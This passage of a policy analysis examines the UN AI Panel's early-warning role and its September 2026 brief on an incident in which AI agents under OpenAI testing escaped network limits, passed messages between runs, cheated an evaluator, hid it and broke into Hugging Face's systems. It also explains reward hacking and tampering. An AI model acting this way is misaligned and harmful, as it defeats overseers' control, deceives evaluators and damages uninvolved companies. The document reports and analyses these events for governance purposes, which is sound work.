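- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
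- Human rights, and in particular the protection of children, matter throughout the development and use of AI.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a useful place to bring them together.

Few governments would object to any of these, which limits their value as guidance. None of the four is about testing advanced models or keeping control of agents, although safety was one of the session's four themes and most groups outside government had ranked it first. The most likely reason for this omission is that governments agreed less about safety than about capacity.

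The summary's point about capacity and access resembles the Panel's finding, but the summary would probably have contained something similar without the Panel. The business groups had made the same point before the report came out, and developing countries had pressed for capacity building since the 2025 negotiations.

Experts at the Brookings meeting two weeks later were cautiously positive. Some thought the report had helped move the UN's discussion of AI beyond capacity building into safety and security. More than one saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and the next steps unclear. They also doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems.

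The United States and China were meanwhile building groups of their own. At a supply chain summit in June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI opportunities. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The UN's advantage is its broad membership, but it has less money and computing power to offer.

### Updates and the plan for May 2027

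The co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June, giving the Panel's first update under the resolution. Governments were asking about a report that would not be published for another 12 days. An update a month or two after each report would be more useful, because delegations could question specific findings and the members could use the exchange in their next edition.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science, technology and innovation. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams, the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Jihoon Cha, the ambassador of South Korea, as co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Panel's next annual report will inform the session, and the members will have to finish it by early April if they want to give governments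 a month to read it instead of five days.

ITU and UNESCO coordinated the Dialogue's secretariat in 2026, but Amandeep Gill said in Geneva that his Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which already coordinates the Panel's secretariat, would take over for 2027. Having one office support both should make planning easier, but it will also make it harder to follow Tucker and colleagues' recommendation to separate the scientists' work from the UN's own policy aims.

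Williams and Cha have the harder task of getting governments to agree on the common understandings. The United States opposed these consultations in August 2025. Other groups can contribute, but only governments will negotiate the result. Governments ranked capacity building first in 2026, so it will probably be prominent in the text. Agreement on safety may be harder to reach.

Resolution 79/325 places the high-level review of the Compact in the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens four months after the May session in New York, although Tanner and colleagues write that the review and the New York session will coincide. The resolution sets no separate deadline for the consultations, so the co-chairs, Williams and Cha, may be able to continue them through the summer.

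## The early-warning role and the September 2026 brief

Resolution 79/325 gives the Panel's members no duty to warn anyone, although the UN often describes the Panel as an early-warning system for AI. Co-facilitators proposed that duty twice, in April 2024 and February 2025, and both times left it out of the next draft. Members can still publish a thematic brief whenever they think one is necessary. They first did so on 21 September 2026, after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

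### Where the phrase comes from

| Text | Horizon scanning | Early warning |
|---|---|---|
| Compact, zero draft, 1 April 2024 | The Panel draws on national and regional work | "As necessary" |
| Compact, Rev1, 15 May 2024 | As in the zero draft | None |
| Compact, Rev2, 26 June 2024 | As in the zero draft | None |
| Compact, adopted text, 22 September 2024 | None | None |
| Elements Paper, 28 February 2025 | The Panel does its own | On fast-changing AI technologies |
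| Zero draft of the resolution, 19 March 2025 | None | None |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August 2025 | None | None |

In the Compact's zero draft, the duty to warn was half a line attached to the six-monthly reports, according to the copy on the United Nations website. It disappeared six weeks later in Rev1, and no public record explains why. The phrase "early warning" was probably not the problem, since states still promised open data systems for early warning of disasters in Rev2, available on the website of the internet registry RIPE NCC. Some governments may have been wary of AI warnings because, unlike flood warnings, they could single out one company's product, but this is only a guess.

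The United Nations Elements Paper went further than the Compact's first draft. It proposed that Panel members do their own horizon scanning, whereas the Compact draft had them rely on other people's. The co-facilitators dropped this within three weeks but kept the paper's proposal for "specialized briefs", which became thematic briefs. These are well suited to giving warnings, but the Panel is not obliged to use them for that.

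Guterres seems to have been the first person to call the finished Panel an early-warning system. At the launch of the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, a month after the Assembly adopted the resolution, he said the Panel would be "the world's early-warning system and evidence engine". The FAQ of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses some version of the phrase five times, once crediting the Secretary-General, but its paragraph on the mandate does not mention warnings.

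Only the Assembly can give the Panel tasks, however Guterres describes it. The early-warning label could also mislead people. A minister who believes a warning system exists may take silence as a sign of safety, when the members might only have had no data or been busy with something else.

### What a warning system needs

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs one of the best-known warning systems, under the International Health Regulations, which legally bind nearly every country. Governments must watch for unusual outbreaks and assess whether each one has a serious impact, is unusual or unexpected, could spread across borders, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If an outbreak meets at least two of these criteria, the government must tell WHO within 24 hours. WHO also follows up news reports and can ask a government to confirm them. Its Director-General takes advice from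 a committee of experts and decides whether to declare an international emergency.

| What the system needs | Health Regulations | The Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Governments must watch for outbreaks, and WHO checks other sources | Members follow research and news, with no duty to monitor continuously |
| Access to data | Governments must report within 24 hours | No right to information from companies or governments |
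| A threshold for alerting | Four published questions | Members' own view that a brief is necessary |
| A channel to decision-makers | Contact points in each country, and a formal declaration | Public briefs, the yearly Dialogue and up to two updates a year to the Assembly |
| A duty to respond | Governments must maintain the capacity to respond, but WHO's advice is not binding | None |

Even the health warning system can fail at the last step, when governments have to act. WHO declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments did little for most of February.

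The channel is the strongest part of the Panel's early-warning role, since members can address all 193 governments at once without asking anyone's permission. The threshold would be the easiest part to fix, because members could publish their criteria for issuing a brief without a new resolution. They might also grade their warnings. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes a scale for loss of control that runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where the means of control have fundamentally failed. With such a scale, governments could compare one warning with the next, and members would have a way to report that nothing had changed.

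Access and response are harder because they would require new duties for companies and governments, which the Assembly can recommend but not impose. They also matter more. In 2025, the institute ran two exercises simulating a loss of control at an AI company and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI systems could already do.

### What briefs gain and lose

Thematic briefs suit warnings because members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can publish them at any time of year, whereas the annual report follows the Dialogue's calendar. At the launch of its preliminary report in July, the Panel promised regular assessments and briefs "as AI evolves".

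Warning early leaves less time for checking. OpenAI published its own technical account of the Hugging Face incident about four weeks before the brief, which left outside specialists little time to examine a draft. Members then released an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders would have it during the Assembly's high-level week in New York, according to Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). The press release also shows some haste, as one quotation contains the same sentence twice.

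The Panel plans to post updated versions of the brief at the same link and list the earlier ones below. This is a sensible compromise, since readers can then see what members corrected. But most readers will probably see only the first version, in the week when it is news.

Not all briefs are warnings. The later one on capacity building, for example, covers a need that governments have discussed for years. Readers can't tell from the name "thematic brief" how urgent members think a subject is, which is another reason to grade the briefs meant as alerts.

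### The incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Panel's summary of the brief, describes events between May and July 2026. During cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI, AI agents got around limits on their network access and exchanged messages between test runs that should have been separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of two companies' systems. The agents did all this without anyone directing the individual steps.

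The agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test and took no customer data, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions over five days, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. That averages one every 25 seconds, too fast for a person to approve each step. OpenAI's staff did not know what was happening for several days, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*.

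OpenAI reported in August that in late May, before the Hugging Face breach, it had noticed models escaping their test environment and let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Stanciuc also writes that OpenAI has confirmed its agents' part in a separate incident in May, involving the software library RubyGems, and that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

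### What the members concluded

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. People did stop these agents, but a company that takes days to notice a problem doesn't have reliable control. Under this definition, a loss of control can be short and fairly minor, unlike the disasters the phrase brings to mind.

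In the press release, Bengio named three conditions that researchers have long thought could together lead to it:

- a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what people intended (here, apparently, a good test result by any available route)
- the capability to pursue that goal, in this case skill at hacking
- an environment that allows it, such as a test system with weak barriers and too little supervision

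He said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". That is partly right. The agents were in OpenAI's tests, a kind of laboratory, but the company they broke into was real and had no part in the tests.

The third condition is the easiest to change, and the brief's most immediate lesson is about basic cybersecurity. The members are more worried about the first condition. Software scores an agent's actions during training, and the training process reinforces those that score well. If the scoring has a gap, an agent can learn to earn the score without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. It can also learn to interfere with the scoring itself, which is called reward tampering. The members worry that current training can produce agents that have their own goals, break safety instructions and hide having done so.

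More capable agents are better at finding gaps and hiding what they do, so other safeguards that hold today may not hold against a later agent that can understand them and plan around them. For the same reason, members take little comfort in people having halted this incident.

They also think governments need to pay attention to agents as well as the models inside them, since an agent's behaviour depends partly on its tools and permissions. A failure at one company can spread to others and across borders, and no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. That is a good argument for a shared warning system, but the Panel's members also see only what others disclose.

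The members do not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. They note that some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible, that others think it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. They do not treat this uncertainty as reassuring. This is an honest account of the research, but it gives a government little help deciding how much money or political effort to spend.

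The press release is worded less carefully in places. It concludes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which suggests a general collapse, and news outlets led with that claim. The incident and the research behind the brief support only the narrower claim that safeguards failed badly at one leading company and may fail more often as agents improve.

Members reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger, including through incident reporting and several layers of protection that keep a single failure from causing an accident. They made no recommendations, but Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story, presented the brief as a call for action.

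### How early was the warning?

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time before the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI sees models escaping their test environment | Almost four months |
| 1 July | The Panel publishes its preliminary report | 82 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 67 days |
| 21 July | The OECD's database lists the incident | 62 days |
| 26 August | The press covers OpenAI's technical account | 26 days |
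| 21 September | The Panel publishes its brief | 0 |

The brief was late as a warning about the breach itself, which anyone who followed AI news had known about for two months. On 22 July, Fortune (2026) was already asking whether the breach would finally make officials act. Some security experts had told the magazine that this would take a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the American nuclear accident of 1979.

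OpenAI saw the most useful early signal in late May. The Panel had no right to that information, and no outside body seems to have received it in time. Even with access, 40 part-time volunteers would have been poorly suited to an emergency that unfolds in days. A national regulator or an incident-reporting office would be better placed, if the law required companies to report. Such reporting is not guaranteed even in Europe, where Constantin notes that the rules may not cover the model OpenAI blamed.

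The delay did allow better evidence to come out. Hugging Face first reported "tens of thousands" of automated actions, then gave a figure of about 17,600 in a later timeline, though the two figures may count different things. By September the members could also use OpenAI's account and an independent investigation by METR. They still depended on what the two companies chose to disclose, and they had no way to learn of similar unreported incidents.

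The preliminary report is better evidence that the Panel gave early warning. In it, the members named agents as their greatest worry, 15 days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The warning was general and came after the first escapes at OpenAI, but governments had it before the public knew of the incident.

The September brief is mostly a warning about more serious failures in future. It may turn out to be early for those failures, but nobody can judge that yet. Its main value for now is in collecting several technical accounts in one document from a body that all governments helped to create, which is useful to a ministry with no AI specialists.

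### Reactions

Two days after the release, Bengio briefed the Security Council alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. France, which held the Council's presidency, had convened the meeting. According to Stanciuc, it was the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Council is probably the best channel for the Panel's warnings because it can adopt decisions that bind states. But the Panel had no standing right to brief the Council, and it needed a president who was interested in the subject.

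Bengio was much blunter than the brief. He told ambassadors that "the dangers are real and imminent", although the Panel's members had declined to estimate timing, and he called for governments to license the most advanced AI. He may be right, but he was speaking at the UN in the same week as the brief, and some delegates probably found it hard to tell his advice from the Panel's findings.

The most detailed criticism came from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of how OpenAI had set up the agents, giving them a fixed goal, closing off the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforcing few limits. In their view, the members treated a company's misconduct as a technical problem with AI.

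The best evidence for this is OpenAI's admission that it saw the escapes in May and let the evaluation continue. The press release also mentions neglected cybersecurity practices without naming who neglected them. But both explanations can be true, since a company can be careless and also use training methods that produce agents that hide what they are doing. If the members are right about training, better supervision at OpenAI would have prevented this breach without removing the cause.

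Tucker and colleagues also object to the brief's language. The brief explains that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind, yet it later says that agents "willingly" risked getting no reward to benefit the group. The critics are right that "willingly" goes beyond shorthand. But they go too far when they treat agents' written reasoning as no more than plausible text, because it can still help investigators predict what an agent will do next. A break-in by agents also does much the same harm to a company whether or not the agents have intentions.

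The critics want more attention to legal liability, which they think already justifies action without any appeal to catastrophe. The members do discuss it, but they raise difficulties about proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. These are real difficulties, because liability works best when a victim can identify who caused the harm and the firm can afford to pay. Hugging Face's case seems to fit those conditions fairly well, but liability works much less well for the severe failures that the members fear. The Panel could have examined the company's conduct more closely without recommending anything, since who knew what in May is a question of fact.

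The critics also ask why the members chose this incident for their first brief. One likely reason is that it was unusually well documented, with accounts from both companies and an outside investigator. If the members had published their criteria for choosing subjects beforehand, the critics would already have an answer.

Outside the UN and the specialist press, *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026), a long article published by the National Human Rights Commission - Lebanon in English and Arabic on 3 October, discussed the warning. The Commission, a public body in a country that does not build advanced AI, is the kind of reader the Panel could serve well.

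No government or company seems to have publicly credited the brief with a decision, and the clearest responses to the incident came before it. Both companies had strengthened their safeguards by 21 July, according to the OECD entry. Later that month, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence, Perrigo reported. Alabama had opened an investigation by 23 August, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). Officials may have used the brief without mentioning it, and no rule requires governments even to reply to it.
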